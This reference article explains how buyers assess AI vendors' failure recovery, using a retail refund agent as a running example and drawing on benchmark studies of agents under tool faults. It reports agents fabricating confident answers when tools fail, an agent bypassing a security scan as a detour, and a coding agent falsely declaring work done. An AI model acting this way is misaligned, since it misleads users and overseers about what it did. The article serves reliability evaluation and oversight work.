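# Failure recovery in AI vendor risk assessments

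## What vendor assessments are and what recovery means

An AI vendor risk assessment is an organisation's review of a supplier, done before it buys an AI system and repeated while it uses the system. Reviewers try to establish whether the product does its job, whether the company behind it is sound, whether it protects data and obeys the law, and what happens if something goes wrong. Failure recovery is part of that last question, and covers what a system and its operators do from the start of a failure until they have restored correct service. It matters more now that vendors sell agents, which are AI systems that act through tools, for example by querying a database, sending a message or issuing a payment. An agent that fails may already have moved money, so recovery can involve more than correcting bad text.

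### How an organisation vets a supplier

Banks have a well-developed version of the process. The Federal Reserve's *Third-Party Risk Management* (2024), a guide for small banks that three US regulators issued together, divides a supplier relationship into planning, due diligence, contract negotiation, ongoing monitoring and termination. The vetting happens in due diligence, when the bank assesses, before it signs, whether the supplier can do the work as expected, follow the bank's policies, comply with the law and operate safely. Staff read audited accounts, policies, audit reports and certifications, and call the supplier's other customers. The regulators also suggest asking whether the supplier can operate through disruptions and recover from them, setting recovery targets in the contract, and reviewing contingency test results once the service is running.

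The Health Sector Coordinating Council's *Third-Party AI Risk and Supply Chain Transparency Guide* (2026) gives a detailed example of AI vendor assessment in American health care. The buyer first writes down the problem the AI should solve, then rates the system by the harm its failure could do, from low (email autocomplete) to critical (an AI-controlled ventilator). The rating determines how thorough the review is. Staff from procurement, security, privacy, legal and the department that wants the system then review the vendor's documents and answers. They produce a scorecard, a list of unmet requirements and a recommendation to approve, approve with conditions or reject. Contract terms and a trial in a test environment follow.

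Buyers typically reassess vendors once a year or at contract renewal, when they check performance again, review the risk rating and update their questions. This is slow for AI products. The Health Sector Coordinating Council notes that AI systems change more often than ordinary software, and that AI features have reached hospitals without an AI review, through updates to products the hospitals already owned.

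### Frameworks, certificates, attestation reports and questionnaires

Much of what reviewers read falls into four kinds of document, which are easy to confuse because each tends to carry the name of a respected organization.

A framework is a published set of outcomes to aim for. *AI RMF Core* (2023), from the US standards agency NIST, groups its outcomes under four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. NIST states that the actions are not a checklist and lets users apply only some of the categories. It is now revising the text. Nobody passes or fails the framework, so a vendor that reports "alignment" with it is describing its own practice, and the buyer can reasonably ask which parts the vendor chose.

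ISO's *Conformity assessment* defines certification as written assurance from an independent body that a product, process, service or system meets specific requirements. ISO writes standards but does not issue certificates; separate certification bodies do. An AI vendor's certificate is likely to be for ISO/IEC 42001, and it means that an auditor found the vendor's management system (its policies, assigned responsibilities and internal reviews) in order. ISO treats testing, which determines the characteristics of an object, as a different activity. A buyer therefore cannot infer from a management-system certificate that anyone has observed the product failing.

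In an attestation report, an auditor gives an opinion on controls that the vendor has described. A control is a specific safeguard, such as a quarterly review of who has access to what. The usual format is SOC 2, from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has published a SOC 2 report on its own testing platform. In METR's *System and Organization Controls Report (SOC 2 Type 1)* (2025), the auditor finds the design of the stated controls suitable as of 1 August 2025. The opinion covers only security, although SOC 2 also has criteria for availability and processing integrity, and it excludes the Amazon cloud services the platform runs on. A Type 1 report covers the design of controls on a single date. For a Type 2 report, the auditor also examines whether the controls worked over a period. CDCK (2026), the company behind the Discourse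 forum software, has a Type 2 report covering June 2025 to May 2026.

The vendor fills in a questionnaire itself. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Consensus Assessments Initiative Questionnaire (AI-CAIQ) v1.1* (2026) combines self-assessment questions, such as whether the organisation reviews its audit policies annually, with a section for justification and evidence. An answer without evidence is a self-report, meaning a statement by the vendor that nobody else has tested. Questionnaires are cheap, and buyers can use them to ask about details that no certificate covers. But the Health Sector Coordinating Council warns that buyers who rely only on standard questionnaires and security certifications, without probing AI-specific risks, may take on systems that later degrade or prove insecure.

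### The deployment and the refund agent

None of these documents has to describe the system as the buyer will run it. Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, argue that assessments should examine the deployment rather than the vendor, product or model. A deployment is one agent as a particular buyer runs it, with its model version, tools, permissions and settings. A product with read-only access in a sealed test environment poses a different risk from the same product with live credentials. A new model version or an extra tool also changes the deployment, so earlier evidence may no longer apply.

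A retailer might buy a customer-support agent that the vendor built on another company's model, and let the agent pay refunds of up to $200 without human approval. When a customer writes that a parcel never came, the agent looks up the order in the retailer's database, checks the refund rules, sends a refund request to an outside payment company, marks the order as refunded and replies to the customer.

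Nominal capability is how well a system does its task when everything around it works. For the refund agent, a nominal question is what share of refund requests it resolves correctly. A recovery question is how the agent establishes whether the customer already has the money before it tries again, if the payment company's reply gets lost after the agent has sent a refund request. The vendor can answer the nominal question from a demonstration, but can answer the recovery question with any confidence only if someone has cut the connection at that moment and then checked both the payment company's records and the agent's.

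### Recovery is not availability, accuracy or security

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines a failure as the change from correct to incorrect service, an outage as the period of incorrect service, and restoration as the change back to correct service. A complete loss of service is only one kind of outage. The paper defines availability as readiness for *correct* service.

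Vendor reviews often use the word more narrowly; the Federal Reserve gives latency, bandwidth and uptime as its examples. Suppose the refund agent is up all day and answers every message within two seconds, but a fault in the order database gives it last week's delivery records, so it rejects valid claims. Its uptime for the day is 100 per cent, but by the 2004 definitions the outage began with the first wrong answer, and recovery has not started because nobody has noticed the problem.

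Accuracy is how often a system gets things right, and a less accurate system can be better at recovery. Suppose Vendor A's agent pays 990 of 1,000 refunds correctly and sends each payment at once, which leaves the retailer with ten wrong payments. Vendor B's agent gets only 950 right, but it holds every payment for a day, and a nightly check catches the 50 mistakes before any money leaves. The drawback is that every customer has to wait.

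A successful recovery can itself compromise security. *The Detour Is the Danger* (2026) describes an agent that must scan a file and verify an authorisation before it uploads a report. When the scanning service goes down, the agent might find another scanner, or it might call the upload tool directly, without an equivalent check. Either way the user's goal is met, but only using another scanner can preserve the original protection. The refund agent could likewise skip a safeguard by paying out while the fraud check is offline. Failures also happen without a security breach, such as when an agent with valid credentials pays a customer twice.

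### Five recovery steps

This reference divides recovery into five steps of its own, similar to those in incident-response guides. Suppose that on a Monday morning the payment company's replies start to go missing, the agent repeats its requests, and some customers receive two refunds.

1. Notice the failure. Every conversation ends with a satisfied customer, so this is a silent failure: one that looks like success to whoever receives the result. Someone has to compare the payment company's records with the order database, or wait for the accounts department to ask.
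2. Stop it spreading. The retailer withdraws the agent's permission to pay and cancels any requests still in the queue.
3. Fall back. Staff process refunds by hand. A fallback is the person, simpler system or other supplier that takes over when the agent cannot continue, and it is worth little if nobody on shift remembers how to do the job.
4. Repair what the agent changed. Someone lists the duplicate payments, recovers the money or writes it off, corrects the order records and tells the customers.
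5. Resume after checking. Engineers confirm that the cause has gone and try the agent on a few refunds under supervision before the retailer gives the permission back.

In practice the steps overlap, and staff may be handling refunds before anyone knows the cause. Agents differ most from older software in the repair step. The Health Sector Coordinating Council's incident guidance covers detection, containment, fallback and criteria for an "all-clear", but the restoration work it lists concerns AI systems, model versions, data and security controls. That may be most of the repair needed for a model that reads scans, but when an agent that pays people fails, mistaken payments outside the system also have to be corrected.

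### Recovery time and recovery point objectives

Contracts usually set two recovery targets. In its contingency planning guide for federal information systems, NIST defines the recovery time objective (RTO) as the longest a system resource can stay unavailable before the effect on other resources and on the business becomes unacceptable. The recovery point objective (RPO) is the point in time before the disruption to which the organisation can recover its data, given its most recent backup, so it limits how much recent data the organisation loses.

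Neither target covers what the system did to the outside world before it stopped. Suppose the refund agent's contract sets an RTO of four hours and an RPO of one hour. The server crashes at 14:40, and the vendor restores the service at 16:00 from the last backup, made at 14:00. The service is down for 80 minutes and loses 40 minutes of data, so the vendor meets both targets.

Between 14:00 and 14:40, the agent paid 30 refunds. The payment company has a record of all 30, but restoring the server deleted the retailer's own record of them and corrected nothing the agent had done. When a customer who never got a confirmation writes again, the agent looks up the order, finds no refund, and pays a second time, as its rules allow.

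Research on agents makes the same distinction. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey, separates internal state from external commitments, such as an issued payment or a sent message, which an agent cannot simply undo because it does not own them. Only 27 of the 435 works in the survey expose any rollback mechanism. *Graph Engineering in the Era of LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes state that a system can rebuild from effects that need compensation, a further action that offsets the earlier one. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) notes that restored agents can issue the same payment again. The paper's AI annotator judged that restoring the agent's own state would have been enough in 35 of 95 failed runs. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) counts an agent's execution as reliable only if it never leaves unintended side effects behind, whatever the outcome.

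The targets also don't cover an agent that keeps running but makes errors. NIST's recovery time measures how long a resource is unavailable. An agent that pays incorrect refunds from Monday to Thursday is available throughout, so none of that time counts.

### Grading the evidence

A questionnaire may mention recovery but require almost no proof of it. The evidence grade measures how much proof an instrument requires, on a scale created for this reference. No regulator or standards body uses the scale.

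| Grade | What the instrument asks for | Sample question about the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing about recovery | What share of refund requests does the agent resolve without help? |
| 1 | That a plan exists | Do you have a written plan for refunds paid in error? |
| 2 | Proof that the plan was exercised | When did you last rehearse that plan, and may we see the record? |
| 3 | Measured results under stated faults on the configuration being bought | With our model version, tools and permissions, block the payment company's reply in 200 test refunds. How many customers were paid twice, and how long did it take anyone to notice? |

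The grade applies to the question, not the vendor. A company with excellent recovery can only answer yes to a grade 1 question, and a company that hasn't touched its recovery plan in three years can give the same answer.

Grade 2 covers a wide range. The Health Sector Coordinating Council recommends joint tabletop exercises, in which the buyer's and vendor's staff talk through an incident, possibly without touching the software. The Federal Reserve's guide describes a bank that asks for much more, insisting on monthly reports of its provider's continuity and disaster recovery tests. Both are grade 2 because neither has to show how the buyer's own deployment behaves under a named fault. Not every purchase justifies grade 3. For example, few buyers would commission fault tests on a word-prediction tool whose mistakes the user sees and deletes.

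Hsu and colleagues propose a similar scale. An agent's profile is "asserted" if it rests on the institution's own documents, "validated" if it rests on tests in the deployment's own environment, and "verified" if a qualified independent assessor has run the same tests. Their top level depends on who runs the tests, unlike the evidence grades, which depend on what the tests cover. A vendor that runs the 200 refunds on the retailer's configuration and submits the figures has supplied grade 3 evidence, but that evidence is still a self-report until someone else checks it.

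## Why task scores do not show how an agent fails

A buyer who asks how good an agent is will probably get a task-success score, which is the share of test tasks the agent completed. Public benchmarks typically report little else. Most of these scores come from tests in which every tool works, and agents with similar scores can behave very differently once a tool fails. If both claims hold, a buyer can't tell from the score what the agent will do when a tool such as an order database goes down.

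The evidence is good but mixed. A team at Princeton found that most of the agents it tested kept nearly all their accuracy when tools failed. A team at Carnegie Mellon found that agents confidently gave wrong answers in 6 to 26 per cent of runs, depending on the model. Much of the difference comes from how each team defined a fault.

### Most scores assume working tools

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a method for marking the results. *AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026) points out that GAIA (general assistant tasks), SWE-bench (software repairs) and ToolBench (calls to thousands of web services) all assume that the tools work. Fault injection means causing failures on purpose to see how a system responds. *ReliabilityBench* (Aayush Gupta, 2025) looked for it in six earlier agent benchmarks and found that five had none and the sixth had it only in part.

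*Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026) lists several exceptions among newer benchmarks, where tools do fail. MCP-Atlas runs tasks against live servers that return real rate limits, and Gaia2 gives each tool a random chance of failing. A score from one of these benchmarks provides some information about recovery, but a single total still combines tasks where something broke with tasks where nothing did.

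### Princeton: small gains in reliability, high scores under faults

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. The newest were GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. The team used 165 GAIA tasks and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench, a simulated customer-service desk where the agent changes bookings and issues refunds. They divided reliability into four dimensions:

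- Consistency: do repeated runs of the same task end the same way?
- Robustness: does the agent keep working when someone rewords the request, changes a data format or breaks a tool?
- Predictability: does the agent's stated confidence match its results?
- Safety: how often does the agent break a rule, and how much harm follows?

An agent can score well on a task and still be inconsistent. If it succeeds in a fraction *p* of its runs, its consistency on that task is (2*p* − 1)². An agent that succeeds in 80 per cent of its runs, which most people would call a decent score, has a consistency of (1.6 − 1)² = 0.36.

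Overall reliability is the average of the first three dimensions. The team reports safety separately because an average can hide a rare disaster. Over 24 months of model releases, accuracy rose steadily while overall reliability improved only a little, with moderate gains on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA. On the customer-service tasks, the most common rule violation was an incorrect charge or refund.

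Fault robustness has its own formula:

R_fault = min(Acc_fault / Acc_0, 1)

Acc_0 is the share of tasks the agent completes under normal conditions, and Acc_fault is the share it completes while the testers inject faults. The score is Acc_fault divided by Acc_0, capped at 1 in case an agent happens to do better under faults. An agent that falls from 80 to 76 per cent scores 0.95, and so does one that falls from 40 to 38 per cent.

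Most models scored close to 1 for fault robustness on τ-bench and high on GAIA, which counts against the argument that task scores do not show how an agent fails. If nearly every agent keeps its accuracy when tools fail, the ordinary score is a fairly good guide to the score under faults. The small gains in overall reliability don't support the argument either, because fault robustness is a third of the robustness score, which is a third of the total, and it was already too close to its maximum to rise much. The agents' weaknesses were inconsistent results and sensitivity to rewording.

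The scoring formula treats every uncompleted task alike. One agent may tell a customer that the order system is down, and another may make up a delivery date. Both get zero for the task, although only the second has misled anyone.

### Carnegie Mellon: how agents fail when a tool fails

Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, separated those two outcomes. They gave four agents 30 multi-step tasks involving real files, small databases and a local web server. On each run, they used one of nine fault types to break one tool call that the task depended on, but left another route to the right answer. They sorted the final answers into correct, fabricated (a wrong or unsupported answer stated as fact) and honest failure (the agent says it couldn't get the data, or gives no result). Two AI judges agreed on 94 per cent of a sample of these labels.

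| Model | Fabricated (%) | Honest failure (%) | Correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | 5.5 | 26.9 | 67.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.0 | 18.1 | 62.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 18.7 | 48.4 | 33.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25.9 | 55.2 | 18.9 |
| All 2,100 faulted runs | 17.3 | 37.1 | 45.6 |

DeepSeek-V4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 had similar shares of correct answers, but around half of Haiku's failures were fabrications, compared with about one in six of DeepSeek's. A buyer who saw only the share of correct answers would miss this difference. DeepSeek's failures would cost much less for a company whose staff can step in when an agent reports a problem.

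Those scores show that a count of successes can miss a large difference in how agents fail, though they don't quite prove that ordinary task scores mislead, because they were measured under faults. A second experiment shows this too. When the team stopped the same four agents from writing out their reasoning before acting, the share of correct answers barely moved, from 45.6 to 45.5 per cent, but fabrication rose from 17.3 to 25.6 per cent.

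The type of fault explained 1.6 times as much of the variation in fabrication as the choice of model did, although the two together explained only about a tenth of it. When the tool returned only part of the data, agents fabricated in 38.3 per cent of runs. That figure probably understates the problem, because in 84 of the 307 runs where this fault occurred, it had nothing to cut or alter. When the operating system denied permission to read a file, agents fabricated in 15.3 per cent of runs and failed honestly in 78.1 per cent.

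### Silent failure starts when an agent accepts bad data

In *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems*, Babu and Agrawal (2026) define a silent failure as an incorrect, unsupported, stale or inconsistent result that the system returns without detecting the problem. They report silent failures as a share of completed outputs.

In one Carnegie Mellon task, the agent had to add up revenue. The tool returned only half the rows, with no error message. The agent added them correctly and reported a total of $32,000, but the true figure was $48,750. Kaynar and colleagues call this silent ingestion, meaning that the agent treats faulty data as valid when it first arrives and then bases a confident answer on it.

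Agents that repeated a visibly failing call three or more times fabricated in 7 per cent of runs, compared with 20.7 per cent for agents that repeated it once or not at all. These results count against the idea that agents fabricate as a last resort after many retries. With partial or malformed data, agents repeated the call at most once in 91 per cent of runs. That alone is weak evidence that they believed the data, since an agent that spots a problem may try another tool instead.

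In a more convincing, controlled comparison, Kaynar and colleagues broke the same call in the same tasks and varied only what it returned. Agents fabricated in 35.2 per cent of runs after misleading partial data, 19.8 per cent after an empty result and 16.0 per cent after an explicit refusal. DeepSeek-V4 fabricated in 25 per cent of runs after partial data and in none after a refusal.

In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) found the same weakness with different tests, running 1,920 trials on six models. Agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3 per cent of trials when a tool returned an error, but in only 58.8 per cent when it returned a plausible wrong value. They also reported problems in 26.8 per cent of trials where the call had worked, so some of that 58.8 per cent may be general caution. Telling agents in the prompt to check each result made no measurable difference.

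Kraishan also found that models with an extended reasoning mode noticed problems 9.3 percentage points less often than their standard counterparts. This does not necessarily conflict with the Carnegie Mellon finding that written reasoning reduces fabrication, because the two teams measured different things. Kraishan counted a problem as noticed only if the agent mentioned it, so an agent that spotted a bad value and said nothing counted as having missed it.

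In AgentCheck, Mazumder and Lia tested five agent setups on 120 scenarios, each with one fault. Two setups used Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the others used DeepSeek V4 Pro, Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4.1 mini. They passed between 77 and 105 scenarios. Every setup did worst when the data was stale, contradictory, irrelevant or empty. In one scenario, the user asked for India's current population and the tool returned the 2011 census figure. Three setups presented that figure as current, although the tool's response included the year.

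A failure may come from how the parts work together rather than from any one of them. *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026) treats silent failure as a property of the whole path from the agent, through the connecting software, to the outside service. For example, a database may send every row while the connector passes on only the first page. The vendor can test its model and the supplier can test its database without either finding the fault.

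### What a checking monitor caught and missed

Kaynar and colleagues then added a monitor to their agents. Once an error appears, a second, stronger model (Claude Sonnet 4.6) reviews each step and can send the agent a correction. Before the agent submits its final answer, ordinary code checks whether the main figures appear in anything the tools returned, and recalculates totals and averages from the rows. The second model then checks only whether the agent answered the right question. If a check fails, the agent gets one chance to revise.

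The team used code checks because the second model could not reliably judge an answer without being able to look up the true one. In an early version, the team only asked that model whether the answer was fabricated, and it rejected 39 correct answers and 46 wrong ones.

With the full monitor, correct answers rose from 45.6 to 56.3 per cent and fabrication fell from 17.3 to 10.8 per cent. The monitor added about six model calls per run, for agents that took 11 steps on average. Claude Haiku 4.5's fabrication fell by 6.9 points, but its correct answers also fell by 5.7 points.

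The monitor helped least with partial data, where fabrication was worst. The rate fell only from 38.3 to 32.1 per cent. No error appeared in these runs, so the monitor never stepped in during 224 of the 324. The final checks helped little because a total calculated from half the rows is consistent with those rows. Instructing the agent never to invent data reduced fabrication overall, but not on partial data, because the agent did not know that anything was missing.

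Babu and Agrawal report better results from a similar design. Their self-healing orchestrator, a control program around the agent, classifies each failure, picks a matching response within a fixed budget and checks the outcome. It completed 98.8 per cent of tasks on a 100-task test, against 94.5 per cent for a system that only retried. In a separate test of plausible wrong outputs, its verifier cut silent failures to zero. But that test used simulated tools and kinds of failure that the designers had anticipated, so it does not show how well the verifier would catch unexpected failures.

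Matching the response to the fault seems to matter. When Mazumder and Lia added automatic retries to their weakest agent, it went from passing three of ten timeout scenarios to all ten. On stale data, it still passed only three or four of ten scenarios, whatever they tried. Retrying a request for an out-of-date record usually returns the same record.

### Why the two studies disagree

The Princeton team injected faults into 20 per cent of calls, which sounds severe. The paper's appendix describes a much gentler test. After a fault, the system tries the call again up to three times, with success rates of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. The share of calls that still fail is therefore:

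0.2 × (1 − 0.3) × (1 − 0.5) × (1 − 0.7) = 0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.021

Out of 1,000 calls, 200 hit a fault. Of those, 179 recover and 21 fail permanently. The appendix describes the agent as doing the retrying, but in the published pseudocode the software around the tool does it. When a call recovers, the agent would see only a short delay and then a normal result. An agent that makes ten calls per task would encounter no failures in about four out of five tasks.

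Even when a call fails permanently, the agent can nearly always recover by simply calling the tool again, because the new call has the same 2.1 per cent chance of failing. Explicit errors such as timeouts and rate limits make up 90 per cent of the faults. Only 5 per cent involve incomplete or truncated data, or about one call in a thousand.

Testers at Carnegie Mellon injected each fault into a call the task needed, and six of the nine fault types, including partial data, recurred every time the agent retried. A fault rate therefore means little unless the tester also reports the type of fault and how long it lasts.

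Differences between the models may explain some of the gap, since no model appears in both studies and Princeton's newest were probably stronger. But most of Princeton's 15 models scored near the maximum, including at least one from early 2024, so mild faults look like the better explanation.

Neither schedule is meant to match the failures a particular business will meet. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues, 2026) tried to get closer by classifying 57,240 discussion threads from public projects that connect agents to tools, and basing its fault mix on the failures people had reported. Permanent faults made up 91 per cent of the mix. Under these conditions, the average task-completion score fell from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10. The paper calls this a stress test, because people are more likely to report a bug that keeps happening than one that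 goes away. Real conditions probably lie somewhere between those in this test and those in Princeton's.

| Study | Models | If the agent repeats a failed call |
|---|---|---|
| Rabanser and colleagues | 15 models, up to GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash | It works about 98% of the time |
| Kaynar and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, DeepSeek-V4, Claude Haiku 4.5 | It works half the time for three fault types and never for the other six |
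| Iannillo and colleagues | gpt-oss-20B and gpt-oss-120B | It usually fails again |
| Kraishan | Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek and Qwen3, each with and without extended reasoning | It normally works, because each fault fires once |
| Gupta, *ReliabilityBench* | Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o | It faces the same chance of a fault again |

The effect of a fault also depends on the task. In ReliabilityBench, agents completed 97.5 per cent of runs when the only fault was partial data, a far better result than Carnegie Mellon's. The ReliabilityBench tasks included booking meetings and placing orders, and were marked on the final state of the system. Kraishan likewise found that wrong values hardly changed what agents did to their environment, though they could change what agents told the user. Incomplete data is most dangerous when the agent has to count, add up or rule something out.

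### Will better models recover unaided?

Several of these models were old or small by late 2026, so the problem may fade with newer and larger ones, but the evidence is mixed. In the Carnegie Mellon study, the larger Llama model did better than the smaller one, and DeepSeek-V4 did better than both, though it still fabricated in 27.2 per cent of its runs on partial data. Iannillo and colleagues found that the larger of their two gpt-oss models kept no greater share of its normal score under faults than the smaller one.

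The best evidence for the objection comes from tests of newer models. In *AgentFaultBench*, Sachin Gupta (2026) tested GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 on small tasks in GitLab, a system that software teams use to manage code and track issues. The faults included requests that never arrived and replies that went missing after the system had made the change. Both models completed every recoverable case with a known outcome (84 out of 84 for Claude Opus 5.5). The much older GPT-4o mini completed 67 under the same basic conditions.

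This is a strong result, but it doesn't show that the models recovered unaided. Every run in Gupta's study used a control layer that recorded each action, waited out rate limits and blocked duplicate changes. The tasks were also simple, and the prompt gave the exact text for the agent to enter. In an earlier experiment on GPT-6.1 Sol, adding recovery advice lowered the success rate by 7.9 points compared with a neutral reminder, and all the losses came during bursts of server errors.

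*MCP Error Messages Written for Developers Hurt the Most Capable Agents Most* (Xu and Wu, 2026) reports a similar sensitivity to wording in five OpenAI models: GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Luna. In one set of scenarios, the agent's login had expired, and it could fix this by calling a login tool with details it had already used. When the error message gave only the cause, GPT-5.5 recovered in 76 per cent of trials and GPT-6 Astra in 75 per cent. When the message also told the reader to run a terminal command, which the agents could not do, recovery fell to 58 per cent for GPT-5.5 and 6 per cent for GPT-6 Astra.

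Two models that looked the same under one error message were 52 points apart under another, with the newer, more capable one doing worse. Xu and Wu suggest that the newest models give more weight to written instructions. Error messages containing such instructions are common. In the 150 widely used tool servers they surveyed, 62 of the 67 suggested fixes for credential errors were to run a terminal command, change a configuration or visit a web page.

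These failures are less dangerous than fabrication. In most trials where GPT-6 Astra made no repair, it left the problem to the user, for example by asking them to sign in again. The failures were also easy to reduce. When the message named the login tool instead of the command, average recovery across the five models rose from 45 to 84 per cent.

Better models seem to handle explicit, temporary faults well, at least with good software around them. But nearly all the faults in these two studies were errors or missing replies, so the studies show little about how the newest models handle truncated data. No agent, however capable its model, can tell that rows are missing if the response contains no sign of it and the agent has no other source to compare it with.

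Telling the agent that a tool's result is faulty can help. *Same Error, Different Recovery* describes a method that attaches a note to each faulty result, stating what is wrong and which tools could help. Across four models, this raised success on a benchmark of failing tools from 10.9 to 28.1 per cent, so most tasks still failed. The method also requires the software to detect the fault first.

### A refund agent with half the order history

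Suppose the retailer's rules require the refund agent to pass a customer to staff after three missing-parcel refunds in a year. One customer has placed 46 orders in the past year and has already had four such refunds. She reports another missing parcel, worth $180. The agent requests her order history, but the connector returns only the latest 20 orders, which include one refund, and doesn't warn that the list is incomplete. The agent applies the rule correctly to the orders it received, refunds the $180 and closes the conversation.

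This counts as a success in a task-success score based on how many requests the agent resolves without help. The payment company's records match the retailer's, so comparing the two doesn't reveal the error. The Carnegie Mellon monitor would probably pass it too, since the returned rows do contain exactly one refund. If the database had returned an error instead, the agent would have been much more likely to report the problem. The same fault can also hurt an honest customer if her order is number 21 and the agent tells her it doesn't exist.

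The repair is simple once someone knows about the problem. The connector can send the total number of orders with the rows, and ordinary code can block the payment when only 20 of 46 rows arrive. A better model might request the missing rows, but the retailer would be relying on it to do so every time.

A general fault test could easily miss this. Suppose the vendor runs 200 test refunds with five tool calls each, using the Princeton schedule. It can truthfully report that it injected faults into 20 per cent of 1,000 calls. On average, about one of those calls would return truncated data, and that data might not be the order history.

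## Undoing and checking an agent's actions

Truncated data can lead an agent to the wrong decision, but a fault can also occur while the agent is carrying out a correct one. Suppose a customer's parcel really is lost, and the refund agent sends a $120 refund request to the payment company but gets no reply for thirty seconds. The agent cannot tell whether the request never arrived, leaving the customer without a refund, or the payment company paid and only its reply was lost.

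### Retry, assume success or stop

*Idempotency Is Not Recovery* (Xu, 2026) describes this dilemma for an agent that updates a support ticket. The agent can retry, assume that the action worked, or stop, and each choice causes a different kind of damage. Suppose 100 refund requests time out in a month, but the payment company had paid 60 of them.

- If the agent retries all 100, 60 customers receive two refunds, and the retailer overpays by 60 × $120 = $7,200.
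- If the agent assumes success, 40 customers never receive the $4,800 they are owed. The order database lists them as refunded, so a customer who complains will hear that the money has gone out.
- If the agent stops, it does no further damage, but staff have 100 cases to look up. If nobody does the looking up, the same 40 customers go unpaid.

A more capable model can't work out which case it is in, because the lack of a reply doesn't reveal it. The agent needs a request that is safe to repeat and a way to find out what happened. Both depend on the software around the agent and on the payment company's systems.

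### What rollback and compensation can undo

Vendors may use "rollback" for any kind of undoing, so it helps to separate five mechanisms.

| Mechanism | What it does | For the refund agent | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollback | Returns a system's own data to an earlier state | Restores the order database from a backup | Payments the agent has already sent |
| Compensation | Offsets one action with a second action | Charges the customer $120 to recover a duplicate refund | Anything the first action caused in the meantime |
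| Idempotency | Ensures that repeating a request has no further effect | The payment company pays once, however many copies of the request arrive | Whether it has paid at all |
| Action ledger | Keeps a durable record of each action, started before the agent acts | Shows that a refund went out and has no known result | What the payment company did |
| Reconciliation | Checks the outside system after an interruption to learn whether an action took effect | Asks the payment company whether it has the refund | How to correct a mistake it finds |

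Compensation comes from databases. Garcia-Molina and Salem described it in 1987 under the name "sagas", for long jobs split into smaller actions, each with a second action to offset it. Compensation is weaker than rollback. The customer who received $240 may have spent it, or may dispute the new charge. The compensating charge can also time out, which leaves the retailer with the original problem.

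Idempotency usually relies on a key, a unique label that the sender attaches to a request. A payment company, for example, stores the key and doesn't pay again if a second request arrives with the same one. Xu points out that the key is useless if the receiving system ignores it.

The key also fails if the sender's software creates a new one for every attempt, because the payment company then sees two separate refunds. A key tied to the conversation prevents duplicate refunds from retries, but not when a customer writes again the next day and starts a new conversation. A key tied to the order and the missing parcel prevents duplicates in both cases.

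### How a ledger and reconciliation settle the refund

With all the parts in place, ordinary code around the agent can handle the timeout:

1. Before sending anything, the software writes a ledger entry with the order number, the amount, the key and the status "in flight". It saves the entry to disk, so that the entry survives a crash.
2. It sends the refund request with the key.
3. No reply arrives. The entry stays "in flight", and the software blocks any other refund for that parcel.
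4. The software asks the payment company whether it has a refund under that key.
5. If the refund exists, the software marks the entry complete and the agent tells the customer. If it doesn't, the software sends the same request again with the same key. If the payment company can't say, the entry stays open and a member of staff takes over.

The key still matters after the payment company reports that no refund was made, because the first request may only be delayed and could arrive a minute after the check. If both requests carry the same key, the customer still receives only one refund.

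If a payment company offers neither keys nor lookups, steps 4 and 5 are impossible, and the retailer would have to wait for a statement of the day's payments and compare it with the ledger. It is better to learn this before signing, but a demonstration in which every reply arrives won't reveal it.

The ledger also has to survive a failure that destroys the other records. In the earlier server-crash example, a ledger kept in the order database would have lost its entries for the 30 refunds too. The retailer could still ask the payment company for every refund since the last backup and add the missing ones to its records.

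Reconciliation has to use the outside system's records rather than the agent's account of its work. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) retells a practitioner's story about an agent that resumed an interrupted programming job. The agent found a nearly finished task list and no unsaved edits, ticked off the remaining steps and declared the job done, but neither attempt had changed anything. The task list and the absence of unsaved edits both came from the same failed attempt, so their apparent agreement was not independent evidence that the work had been done.

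The retailer can't tell from a ledger whether a customer deserved the refund. The ledger would show the $180 refund to the customer with four earlier claims as complete and paid exactly once, even though the agent had received only part of her order history.

### Xu's fault-injection study

Xu built a runtime, the software layer that carries out an agent's actions, with all of these protections except rollback and compensation. The runtime also checks that each action is authorised and seals its records against tampering. Xu then injected ten kinds of fault, including crashes just before and just after an action, lost replies and duplicate requests. The agent could add an alert, create or update a ticket, or change a case's status.

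Two language models had produced the 96 proposed actions in advance from 24 invented cases. Xu replayed the actions in 7,513 trials on Windows and the same number on Linux. A separate record at the receiving end showed what had happened. Xu compared the full runtime with three simpler set-ups that could neither suppress duplicates nor recover, and with versions of it that each lacked one protection or group of protections.

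| Outcome, on each platform | Full runtime | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Action repeated after a crash or duplicate request | 0 of 200 | 117 of 200 in each simpler set-up |
| Action repeated after a lost or late reply | 0 of 100 | 66 of 100 in each simpler set-up |
| Action took effect but the ledger never recorded an ending | 0 of 170 | 170 of 170 without the ledger functions |
| Successful recovery | 300 of 300 | 200 of 300 without the ledger functions |
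| Result still unknown after a crash that followed the action | 0 of 100 | 100 of 100 without reconciliation |

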